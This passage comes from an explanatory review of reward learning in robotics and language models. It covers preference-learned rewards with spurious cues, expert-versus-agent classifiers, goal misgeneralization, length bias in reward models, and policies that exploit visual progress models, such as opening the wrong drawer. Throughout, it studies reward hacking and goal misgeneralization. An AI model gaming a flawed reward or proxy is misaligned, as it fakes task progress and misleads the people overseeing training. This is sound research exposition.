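In Feeding, the network learned something close to the signed distance in the worked example. In nearly all the attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved in that direction, even past the mouth, where a correct reward would start to fall. The robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

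The learned reward for Itch Scratching had the same problem with a signed distance, and it also rewarded movement in the last two joints of the arm. The robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch. A real scratch must touch the right spot, move a minimum distance from the previous contact point and stay below a force limit. The network already had all the measurements needed to detect a scratch, but it did far better when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether one had occurred. They suspect that simple correlations, which hold throughout an attempt, keep the network from learning a rule in which measurements matter only in combination.

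Preference learning doesn't always fail in this way. In HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs. With enough comparisons, the learned reward ranked the policies roughly correctly. The three main failures involved small networks that took joint positions and distances as inputs and learned from preferences generated by a formula, so they don't show how often rewards learned from human judgements fail.

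### Extra inputs, wrong labels and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues next looked for conditions that make the problem worse. One is the presence of distractor features, inputs that play no part in the true reward. In Reacher, these are the joint angles, the joint speeds and the coordinates of the target. The distance from the fingertip to the target is a separate input. Removing all the distractors drastically improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number kept.

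Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the learned reward depended in the wrong way on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the robot does need to know. Even a perfect list of relevant inputs therefore does not guarantee a sound reward. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) attributes the distractor problem to how little information a comparison carries on its own, and its method adds a stated reason to the comparison.

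Wrong labels also did damage out of proportion to their number. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect judge:

- one who chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and so sometimes picked the worse attempt when the two were close;
- one who gave less weight to the early part of an attempt;
- one who skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad;
- one who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

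Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. The judge who followed the Bradley–Terry probabilities mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs. The judge who skipped pairs gave no wrong answers, but the reward was then trained on less information about how bad attempts compare with each other, which an optimiser may well need early in training.

For Feeding, they also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using EPIC, a distance that is zero when two rewards are equivalent and that depends on the situations over which it is computed. In the situations used to train the reward, the reward learned from noisy choices was closer to the truth than the one learned from perfect choices (0.136 against 0.165). In the situations that policies reached during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130), so anyone who compared the two rewards on the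 training data would have chosen the one that was less accurate there.

Results were even worse when the reward function lacked some of the information the judge cares about. In a separate Feeding experiment, a reward function given all the relevant information led to 97.3% success. When Tien and colleagues removed the information about the food, such as how much had reached the mouth and how much had fallen on the floor, success fell to 4.0%. The robot moved the spoon accurately to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

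A policy could learn the task without observing the food. When trained on the true reward, it succeeded 99.0% of the time, because its reward still fell whenever food fell, and that was enough for it to learn to keep the spoon level. The learned reward had no information about falling food, and it gave more weight to distance, a relevant input it still had, and to a joint angle and two parts of the arm's movement that were irrelevant to the task. Many camera-based systems probably also lack relevant information, since a person who judges a meal cares about things like temperature that an image doesn't show.

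All these policies ended up in situations unlike the reward's training data, so an obvious remedy is to penalise them for going there. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the reward's training data from a policy's behaviour and used it to estimate the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. They then subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward. They tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10. None helped, and performance got even worse. The classifier was a learned network, fixed before the new policy began to train, so the policy could exploit its mistakes as well as the reward's. This result counts against that particular penalty, but Tien and colleagues expect that another form could still work.

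### Why a classifier relies more on the wrong cue as the agent improves

An expert-versus-agent classifier doesn't need comparisons, but it keeps learning while the agent trains. Early on, it can identify the agent by its clumsiness. As the agent improves, that difference shrinks, and Żołna and colleagues point out that the classifier must then rely increasingly on whatever differences remain, including irrelevant ones.

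The effect follows from the formula for the reward. Let $p_E(s)$ and $p_A(s)$ be how often scene $s$ occurs in the expert's and the agent's recordings. The best possible classifier, trained on equal numbers of each, outputs $D(s)=p_E(s)/(p_E(s)+p_A(s))$. The reward $-\log(1-D(s))$ then becomes

$$\log\left(1+\frac{p_E(s)}{p_A(s)}\right).$$

A scene earns a high reward if it is much more common in the expert's recordings than in the agent's.

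Suppose the task is to lift a block, and the block is in the air in 60% of the expert's frames. The light is bright in 75% of the expert's frames and 25% of the agent's. The agent can't change the light, and its brightness is unrelated to whether the block is in the air. The table gives the reward for two of the agent's frames, early and late in training.

| Frame | Agent has the block up in 5% of frames | Agent has the block up in 50% of frames |
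|---|---|---|
| Block lifted, dim light | 1.61 | 0.34 |
| Block on the table, bright light | 0.82 | 1.22 |

At first, lifting the block affects the reward more than the lighting does. Once the agent is nearly as good as the expert, a bright frame with the block on the table earns over three times as much reward as a dim frame with the block in the air. By then the reward contains little information about the task, even though the lighting has not changed and the classifier uses its data as well as possible.

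### A gripper's colour and a hundred block positions

Żołna and colleagues tested this with simulated robot arms. For each task, people steered the arm through 100 demonstrations. Over 200 steps, an agent earned one point for each step on which the task was complete, but the researchers used these points only for evaluation.

In one test, the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour from the agent's. The agent became worse at lifting the block, even though the ordinary method included a partial safeguard called actor early stopping. This safeguard ends an attempt once the classifier's score has stayed high for a while or after a fixed number of steps. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the agent's recordings, so success still helps the classifier recognise the expert.

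Żołna and colleagues also tried an artificial classifier that always gave expert frames a reward of one and agent frames zero, as a classifier that separated them perfectly by colour would. With this reward, the agent scored about half as much on the simple lifting task as it did with their own method. The agent's own actions never earned a reward, but it could still learn something because its training data also included the expert's frames. When extra blocks were on the table, it scored less than five points.

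Extra blocks lowered performance even when the robot looked the same in both sets of recordings. With early stopping, the ordinary method scored about 165 points for lifting a block on an otherwise empty table and about 30 when two other blocks were present. The classifier had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. The agent's attempts began with the blocks in other positions, so the classifier could tell an attempt from a demonstration before the arm had moved. When Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training attempts from the positions in the demonstrations, performance improved a great deal.

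Memorising positions is close to ordinary overfitting, so a held-out test can detect it. The classifier's output approached one for the demonstrations it had trained on but fell below one half for 25 new ones, so it misclassified new expert recordings as the agent's. The same test would not detect reliance on the gripper's colour.

It can be hard to tell which cue a classifier is using. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop game in which a player moves a peg to hit a ball, varied only the distance between peg and ball and recorded the classifier's output. The classifier always rated the situation as more expert-like when the peg was closer to the ball. Rewarding closeness is reasonable, but the agent trained on the classifier played badly. The expert also moved much more slowly than the agent, at up to 0.2 metres per second against 1.0, so the classifier may have been separating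 the two mainly by speed. Its overall accuracy of 55 to 60% looked normal and did not reveal the problem.

### Teaching the classifier what to ignore

Żołna and colleagues' remedy uses two extra sets of scenes, called constraining sets, one from the expert and one from the agent. The two sets differ only in ways unrelated to the task, so if the classifier can tell them apart, it must be using irrelevant features.

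Let $G(s_E,s_A)$ be the usual training objective, which is high when the classifier separates expert scenes from agent scenes. The new method maximises

$$G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf{1}\left[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)\ge \tfrac12\right]G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A),$$

where $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ come from the constraining sets. The bracket equals one when the classifier is right at least half the time on those sets and zero otherwise. Whenever it is one, training pushes the classifier to forget the features that separate them.

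An easy way to build the sets is to take the first ten frames of every recording. Neither the expert nor the agent has done anything yet, so any difference between their frames must come from colour, lighting or the arrangement of objects. Recordings of random movements in both settings worked about equally well, and neither method required anyone to list the irrelevant features.

With this change, the agent lifted the block better than the human demonstrators when the gripper's colour differed, and it scored about 180 points with the extra blocks. It also reached expert level on four tasks without any planted cue, including stacking and insertion, where the ordinary method without early stopping failed. The change worked only when combined with random changes to the brightness, cropping and rotation of the images, without which the agent scored only about 10 with the extra blocks.

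Early frames can only expose cues that are visible before the task begins. In the staff kitchen, these would include the colour of the counter and the position of the kettle, but not the tap of the spoon or the step out of the camera's view, which happen during or after the work. To build a constraining set for the tap, someone would have to know already that the tap doesn't matter, then choose pairs of scenes that differ in the tap but not in anything that matters to the task. Żołna and colleagues accept that the designer must supply this kind of knowledge, but say that partial knowledge still helps.

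*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar idea for language models: training on ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in an irrelevant feature such as length. Each answer counts as the winner half the time, so a model gains nothing by favouring the longer one. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the model's score is a weighted sum of features. In that case, a tie changes only the weights on irrelevant features, and it changes nothing if the model already scores the two answers equally. The most useful ties therefore tend to be those where the model's two scores are furthest apart. As with the constraining sets, somebody has to decide that the two answers are equally good.

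### When the reward is right and the policy is still wrong

In goal misgeneralization, the policy learns a different aim even though the training reward is correct, as with the agent that ran past the coin. In the earlier failures, the reward was wrong or had stopped being informative.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent on a grid with a particularly simple reward. It gains a point for each apple and loses one each time a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which destroy monsters but earn no points. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was a good policy. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early on, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Langosco and colleagues found something similar in a maze where only opening chests earned a reward. The agent had trained with few keys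 and many chests. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests.

The behaviour alone may not show whether the reward was at fault, but scoring that behaviour with the reward used in training does. The coin agent's reward was sound, because it gives nothing to a run that misses the coin. The learned Reacher reward rated spinning above competent reaching, so that reward was faulty.

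Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization only for policies that keep the abilities the intended task requires but behave in a way that fits another goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by scoring policies on a goal they were never trained on. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese earns a point for reaching the corner where the cheese used to be. When policies found less cheese, they tended to do better on the substitute goal, so they could still navigate.

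The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes misspecification, where the goal given to a system is an imperfect proxy, from misgeneralisation, where a system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Reward misidentification involves both, because the reward network learns the wrong lesson from the comparisons and the policy then trains on a misspecified goal. If the policy also misgeneralises from that faulty reward, correcting the reward would remove only one of the two errors.

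Whether the reward is correct affects what extra practice can achieve. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin agent did much better when the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of its training levels. The reward was correct in those levels, so the agent only needed to encounter them. When the reward is misidentified, more varied practice mostly gives the policy more chances to earn reward without pursuing the goal, unless someone judges the new behaviour. Tien and colleagues added such judgements over 50 rounds. In each round, they took ten new attempts from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the old attempts, and updated the reward and the policy. The learned reward's test error stayed very low, but the policies remained poor. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and it doesn't rule out that better-chosen comparisons would help.

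### Length in rewards for text

Reward models that score the answers of language models make comparable mistakes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a wordy version of the correct answer, nearly three times as long. An older model built on the DeBERTa network preferred the shorter correct answer to the wrong one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, and the wordy correct answer 83.7% of the time. A newer model from AllenAI, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias. It preferred the shorter correct answer to the wrong one 81.2% of the time, but the wordy correct answer only 56.2% of the time. Penalising length during reinforcement learning can also replace a length bias with another bias.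 *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model with such a penalty, along with a standard KL penalty for drifting from its starting point. As the length penalty increased, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%.

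## Which visible cues are mistaken for progress in video?

Progress models tend to rate later frames of a video as closer to success, even when they aren't, because many of them are trained with elapsed time as the measure of progress. Other things besides the task also change over time in a successful video, so a model can learn to treat those changes as progress too.

### Labels taken from the clock

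The simplest method gives frame $t$ of a clip with $T$ frames the label $t/T$. The frame halfway through gets 0.5, the last frame gets 1, and a network learns to predict the label from the image. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, label pairs of frames instead. For frames $u$ and $v$, the target is

$$d_{uv}=\frac{v-u}{T-1},$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the second frame of the pair came earlier in the clip. While the robot practises, its reward at each step is the predicted distance from its previous frame to its current one.

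Neither formula contains anything about the task. Let $z$ be the share of the work that is done, and let $h$ be the position of something irrelevant, such as a hand that gradually withdraws. If both rise steadily from 0 to 1 in the training clips, the prediction

$$wz+(1-w)h$$

equals $t/T$ in every frame, whatever the value of $w$ between 0 and 1. The clips therefore can't determine $w$. A robot that withdraws its gripper without doing any work has $h=1$ and $z=0$, and it scores $1-w$.

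A cue that changes only briefly can also be mistaken for progress. If the tea clips last 100 seconds and people spend the last ten withdrawing their hands and stepping back, the progress label rises by 0.1 during those ten seconds, as it does during any other ten. The deserted counter appears only in those seconds, so every frame that shows it has a label above 0.9.

Time remaining is a sound label within successful clips. Liu and colleagues show that it matches the number of steps still needed if the demonstrator always takes the quickest route and each image shows which stage the task has reached. Problems arise when the robot does something the demonstrators never did.

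Liu and colleagues try to prepare the model for this by including pairs in reverse order to stand in for mistakes. Without these pairs, performance dropped sharply on two simulated tasks where failed grasps are common. But reversing a clip doesn't separate $z$ from $h$, because both fall together. The model learns to treat both undoing the work and bringing the hand back as bad, in the proportion set by $w$.

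A model trained this way can still be useful. With 100 demonstrations per task and a separate signal for success, TimeRewarder led to nearly perfect performance on nine of ten simulated tasks. Liu and colleagues also show a failed attempt in which the robot made the motions of opening a window without touching the handle. Two earlier methods rewarded the motions because they looked right, while TimeRewarder's estimate rose only when the robot made meaningful contact. This is only one example, but it shows that a model trained on timing can avoid rewarding motions that merely look successful.

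### Tasks that go back and forth

The label is also ambiguous when the same view appears twice in a task. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches for a drawer, opens it, puts something inside and withdraws. The hand looks the same on its way in, four steps from the end, as it does on its way out, one step from the end. A model given one image at a time can do no better than predict the average, 2.5 steps.

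Over the sequence, the true distances to the end are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, while the predictions are 5, 2.5, 3, 2, 2.5 and 0. The step after the hand first reaches the drawer is real progress, but the predicted distance grows from 2.5 to 3, so the robot loses reward for it. Wiping a table or stirring a cup would create many such repeated views. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model a short history of frames so it can distinguish the two visits, and they list frequent back-and-forth motion as a limitation.

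If a robot drops a cup halfway through a clip, the progress label $t/T$ keeps rising while the cup lies on the floor. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event2Reward* that engineers can't simply add failed recordings to the training data and label them by elapsed time, because the model would learn to reward the drop.

### What human video adds

Videos of people are much easier to collect than robot demonstrations, but they bring further cues, only some of which come from the difference between hands and grippers. In first-person video, the camera moves with the wearer's head. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of such video that a hand's position relative to the camera can change because either the hand or the camera moved.

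People also pause, or leave one job to do another. Suppose someone needs 40 seconds for a task, and a frame at 20 seconds is labelled 0.5. If the person then answers the phone for 40 seconds before finishing, the same frame is labelled 0.25, though the work done is the same. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, add that the start and end times of clips in large video collections aren't always accurate. If a clip ends late, its labels count whatever the person did next as progress on the task.

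Verghese and Atkeson compared two rewards on a real robot arm. VIP, an earlier method, learned from first-person human video to estimate how far an image is in time from a picture of the goal. Their own method predicts how points on the relevant objects will move between frames of human video. The robot earns reward at each step when the objects move in the predicted direction, regardless of how its arm moves. Each policy started from ten demonstrations and practised for 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes.

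| Success rate | Open microwave | Fold cloth | Wipe counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 45.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| After practice with VIP | 23.3% | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| After practice with object motion | 76.7% | 73.3% | 56.7% |

Practice with the VIP reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one cloth-folding run, the robot stopped picking up the first corner, moved its gripper straight to the opposite corner and stayed there. The goal picture showed the gripper above the two stacked corners, and VIP rewarded the gripper's position rather than the cloth's. In one attempt at the microwave task, the robot missed the handle and pulled back anyway. VIP still gave it some reward, while the object-motion reward gave it none because the microwave hadn't moved.

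These cases show that a robot's reward can depend on the position and movement of the arm. The effect of the gripper's position didn't come only from human video, since the goal picture showed a robot. The arithmetic shows that pauses, interruptions and badly placed cuts could also distort a reward, but the experiment compared whole methods, so we can't tell how much each contributed. VIP was also a general model, whereas Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate model for each task.

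Rewarding object motion removes only some of the misleading cues. In the staff kitchen, people stepping out of view would no longer affect the reward, but the robot would still be rewarded for turning the cup's handle to the right, because the cups move that way in the videos.

Human videos may help little without some footage of the robot's own setting. Liu and colleagues recorded 20 human demonstrations for each of three tasks and combined them with a single simulated robot video. The combination worked much better than either source alone, and the human videos by themselves led to low success.

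### The robot that opened the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what a policy learns when a visual reward model scores its practice attempts. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further without completing the task.

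The main reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model trained on more than a million robot recordings, including failures. It received the instruction and eight frames of each attempt, and the reward was its estimate of the chance of success at the last frame. A second set of runs used RoboReward-8B, a model trained to grade finished attempts from 1 to 5 (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026, *RoboReward*). A control group trained on the simulator's own record of how much of the task was complete. All the policies started from the same network, which opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and made a wrong-drawer failure in 14.1%.

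| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The uncertainty is about three to five points either way, so the small rise in the control group could be due to chance. The large rises are unlikely to be, and both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. When Luo and colleagues ran the trained policies on a physical robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after Robometer training and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

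An engineer watching the success rate would have seen it go up. Robometer also passed the usual accuracy test. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. It did so only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, barely better than chance, but these cases made up only about a sixth of all failures and hardly affected the overall accuracy.

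Robometer seems to have detected that a drawer had been opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

### Why training favours failures that look like progress

A reward can do harm even if it scores successes at least as high as wrong-drawer failures. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.61. Most of the starting policy's attempts were neither. They achieved very little and brought the average over all attempts down to 0.32, well below the average for wrong-drawer failures.

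Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. If $p_0(\tau)$ is the starting probability of an attempt $\tau$ and $r(\tau)$ its score, the best new policy has

$$p(\tau)\propto p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is large, the policy changes only slightly, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of everything it can replace, even if success scores higher.

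The averages in the drawer figures imply a score of about 0.18 for failures other than opening the wrong drawer. As a rough calculation, if every attempt scored the average for its kind and $\beta$ were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, wrong-drawer failures would rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Training replaces attempts that look hopeless with ones that look promising, but the reward is nearly the same for successes and wrong-drawer failures.

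The formula uses only the starting policy's attempts, so researchers can use it to make predictions before training. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, where the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube took the place of stacking the right one, and those were the two outcomes to compare. When the cubes were close in colour, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. They therefore predicted trouble in only one of three arrangements, the one with a near-red decoy in the second position. Training with Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

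Comparing these averages correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine sets of training runs on the two tasks. Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions in advance. The check needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, but someone must first have thought of the wrong object as a possible failure.

They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, re-renders the frames and sends them to Robometer. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looks as if it opened nothing. With this change, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, and wrong-cube stacks disappeared in the arrangement where they had reached 69%. The fix uses the instruction to identify which object was meant, information that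 Robometer had failed to use.

### Twenty-seven reward models and real failures

Two tasks are too few to show how widespread the problem is. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks. The robots had made the failures by themselves. Annotators checked every attempt frame by frame and marked when the robot achieved or lost each part of the task.

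Liang and colleagues built test sets around four situations in which the picture and the task can disagree:

- **Motion without effect.** The robot wipes a table and the stain remains, or presses a switch that doesn't flip.
- **A broken condition.** The robot places an object neatly in the wrong destination, uses the wrong object or does things in the wrong order.
- **A lost achievement.** The robot puts books on a shelf, then knocks the shelf over.
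- **A hidden view.** The camera doesn't show what a judge would need to see.

The main test measured whether a model's score moved in the right direction when the state of the task changed from one second to the next. The overall measure, macro-F1, averages separate scores for detecting rises and falls. About nine in ten changes were rises, so always answering "rising" scores about 0.47, which beat half of the specialised models that received a single camera view. The general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest overall score, 0.63, when it compared two frames at a time.

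The table gives results for four specialised models and for two general-purpose ones that received the whole video in order. All the measures have a maximum of 1.

| Model | Agreement with the clock on successful videos | Ranking of final outcomes | Detecting falls | Overall direction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | about 0.47 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
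| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

Researchers often evaluate progress models by the measure in the first column. A clock that ignores the video gets a perfect score on it, so the measure can't show whether a model has learned anything beyond elapsed time. On videos where the task went backwards or ended unfinished, nearly two thirds of the models usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

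The models had particular trouble recognising when an object was put in the wrong place. General-purpose models reported setbacks far more often than usual when an object was dropped, but hardly more often than usual when it was put in the wrong place. Some specialised models did better, though none caught more than half of these misplacements. Unlike a drop, a neat placement in the wrong spot looks like progress until one checks the instruction.

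The models responded more clearly when progress was lost. Robometer detected more than half of these losses. When a robot knocked over the bookshelf, five of the nine models that Liang and colleagues plotted lowered their scores, but two ended with a higher score than before the fall.

The scores can still be useful for sorting finished recordings, which requires only that good attempts tend to rank above bad ones. Attempts in Robometer's top tenth were about twice as likely to be fully complete as attempts picked at random. The same was true of RoboReward, even though it was among the worst at detecting falls. But a robot trained to maximise the score will also find bad attempts that score highly.

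### Teaching with failures

Progress models learn mostly from success because most recorded demonstrations succeed. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues created failed examples from successful recordings. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short and graded them as partly complete. They then added robot attempts from the RoboArena collection, which includes natural failures graded by people.

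On their own benchmark, a model trained with all this material was wrong by an average of 0.85 grades on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 1.45 without the constructed failures. But most of the benchmark comes from the same construction process, with people checking the results. On the RoboArena attempts alone, the constructed failures made almost no difference (0.81 with them and 0.80 without).

The larger RoboReward model was still useful for training a robot. Practice with the model's grades raised a real robot's success rate from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer, compared with 75% and 90% using human judgements. The model's later trouble with the cabinet is consistent with how Lee and colleagues made their failure examples, by changing the instruction or shortening the video. Changing the instruction trains the model to tell tasks apart, and shortening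 the video again pairs less elapsed time with a lower grade. Neither method shows a robot doing the right thing to the wrong drawer, which is the kind of example Luo and colleagues recommend adding.

Nie and colleagues use real failures without having to say how complete each frame is. For a robot that drops a cup and picks it up again, annotators mark a moment before the drop, the drop itself and the recovery. If $p_a$ and $p_r$ are the model's scores before the drop and after the recovery, and $p_t$ is its score in between, the training penalty is

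$$\left[p_t-\min(p_a,p_r)+m\right]_+^2,$$

where $m$ is a margin and the bracket counts as zero when it is negative. With scores of 0.60 before and 0.65 after, and a margin of 0.1, the model pays a penalty until its score during the drop is below 0.50. Here the task state falls while the clock runs on, so the example discriminates between them in a way that a reversed clip cannot.

After 30 minutes of practice on real robots, policies trained with this model succeeded in 60.0% of attempts at three precise insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for policies trained with Robometer. On three easier tasks, the success rates were 90.0% and 81.7%.

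This approach is safer partly because Nie and colleagues keep a separate reward for completing the task and add only the change in estimated progress, $\gamma p_{t+1}-p_t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards. If the progress score counts as zero once the attempt has ended, these terms cancel over the whole attempt to leave a discounted total of $-p_0$, which depends only on the starting scene. False progress can then slow the robot down or send it the wrong way for a while, but it can't make a failed attempt earn more reward than a successful one. Luo and colleagues trained their policies on the reward model's score itself, without this protection. The protection depends on a reliable judge of completion, and if that judge is another visual model, it may also be misled by incidental cues.

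### When only the camera changes

A progress estimate should stay the same if someone moves the camera but the robot does nothing different. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely four rewards learned from video meet this standard. VIPER and Diffusion Reward score how well a recording fits a video-generating model, while ReWiND estimates progress. DiTaR, the paper's own method, tries to separate what the instruction describes from everything else in the picture, and scores only the first part. The table shows how much the average reward changed on videos of real, successful attempts.

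| Change to the video | DiTaR | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 4.2% | 10.2% | 32.3% | 60.8% |
| Camera turned by 8° | 4.3% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| Strong change of lighting | 1.6% | 29.5% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| Segments shuffled in time | −7.0% | −11.8% | −1.6% | +19.1% |

The first three changes don't alter the robot's actions, so the ideal figure is zero. Shuffling the segments destroys the order of the task, so the reward should fall, but ReWiND's rose. DiTaR's reward was the steadiest under changes of camera and light, but on these videos it also changed only slightly when the segments were shuffled. In simulation, it changed by 19% to 28% for camera and light and fell by 29% for shuffled segments. In the main experiments, DiTaR had learned from much more varied video than the other methods, which may account for some of its advantage.

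The robot policy π0 was misled because it used camera position as a cue for which task to do. For a progress model, camera position affects what the image can show. For example, a cube resting on another cube may look the same as a cube standing behind it. In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) adapted Robometer to individual simulated tasks using cameras on one side of the scene, then tested it from elsewhere. For pushing a cube, the average error on a 0-to-1 scale was 0.07 from familiar directions and 0.16 from the far side. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for inserting a peg, but didn't rise for picking up a cube.

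One remedy is to tell the model where the camera is by giving it the camera's line of sight for each small patch of the image. With a single camera on the cube-picking task, this cut the error by 14% to 27%, depending on the camera group. Seeing what the robot's arm hides still requires a second camera.

Adding a camera can make progress estimates worse if the model judges each view separately. In one test, the original Robometer's estimates from the best single camera had a correlation of 0.79 with true progress, but averaging them with estimates from the worst camera reduced the correlation to 0.43. Tu and colleagues instead let the model process both views together, so that it could use one to interpret the other. Doing this and giving the model the camera positions reduced the error by 41% to 69% compared with averaging. On cube picking, most of the improvement came from the joint processing.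 Liang and colleagues also found that the way views are combined matters, as extra cameras helped the five models with a separate input for each view but not the one that received all the views tiled into a single image.

Adding cameras doesn't enable a model to detect when the task is out of view. In Liang and colleagues' test, hiding the decisive view lowered the scores of nearly every model, and none of the models could report that the evidence was insufficient. Most models that compared two frames at a time kept reporting progress even when the camera showed nothing of the task.

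On a real robot, Tu and colleagues' method reduced the average error from 0.103 to 0.081. The labels in that test rose linearly with time and reached 1 at 95% of each demonstration. Tu and colleagues also scored reversed, frozen and interrupted versions of the clips, which a method that tracked only elapsed time would get wrong. However, the recordings contained no real failures, and no robot has yet practised with the scores.

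## Can demonstrations alone show which regularity was the goal?

A progress model that tracks elapsed time and one that tracks progress on the task give similar scores to clips where everything goes smoothly, so more such clips won't distinguish them. A learner trying to infer a demonstrator's goal faces the same problem. Demonstrations can show which regularity was the goal only if some of them contain behaviour that is more likely under one explanation than under the other.

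Suppose the tea company has 200 clips, and in every one the person taps the spoon and ends up with good tea. Perhaps these people want tea and tap out of habit. Or perhaps they want the tap, and the tea comes along with it. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two explanations:

$$\frac{P(\text{tea}\mid\text{clips})}{P(\text{tap}\mid\text{clips})}=\frac{P(\text{tea})}{P(\text{tap})}\times\prod_{i=1}^{200}\frac{P(\text{clip}_i\mid\text{tea})}{P(\text{clip}_i\mid\text{tap})}.$$

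If both explanations predict every clip equally well, each factor in the product is 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1:1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many clips there are.

Now suppose that 2% of the clips, or four of them, are discordant. All the spoons are in the dishwasher, say, so somebody stirs with a wooden stick, drinks the tea and never looks for a spoon to tap. If people who want tea are three times as likely to do this as people who want the tap, each of these clips multiplies the odds by 3, and the four together give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, or 81:1 in favour of tea. The other 196 clips contribute nothing. A company with only those four clips would know as much about this question as one with all 200, and more than one with 10,000 clips of people tapping. (The 81:1 also assumes that the four clips are independent. If they all come from one person on one morning, they are worth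 less.)

The ratio for an ordinary clip is 1:1 only because the first explanation includes the habit. Suppose an engineer's model assumes that people who want tea tap 90% of the time, while people who want the tap always do it. Each ordinary clip then favours the tap as the goal by 10:9, and 200 clips together favour it by about 1.4 billion to one. If the model of people is slightly wrong, more clips can therefore make a learner very confident of the wrong answer.

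### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has to choose among all possible rewards, not just between two explanations. The basic theorem about which rewards fit the demonstrator's behavior comes from Ng and Russell (2000), and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates it. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, the reward $R$ depends only on the situation, and the demonstrator always acts optimally. It also assumes that the learner knows the environment and what the demonstrator would do in every situation.

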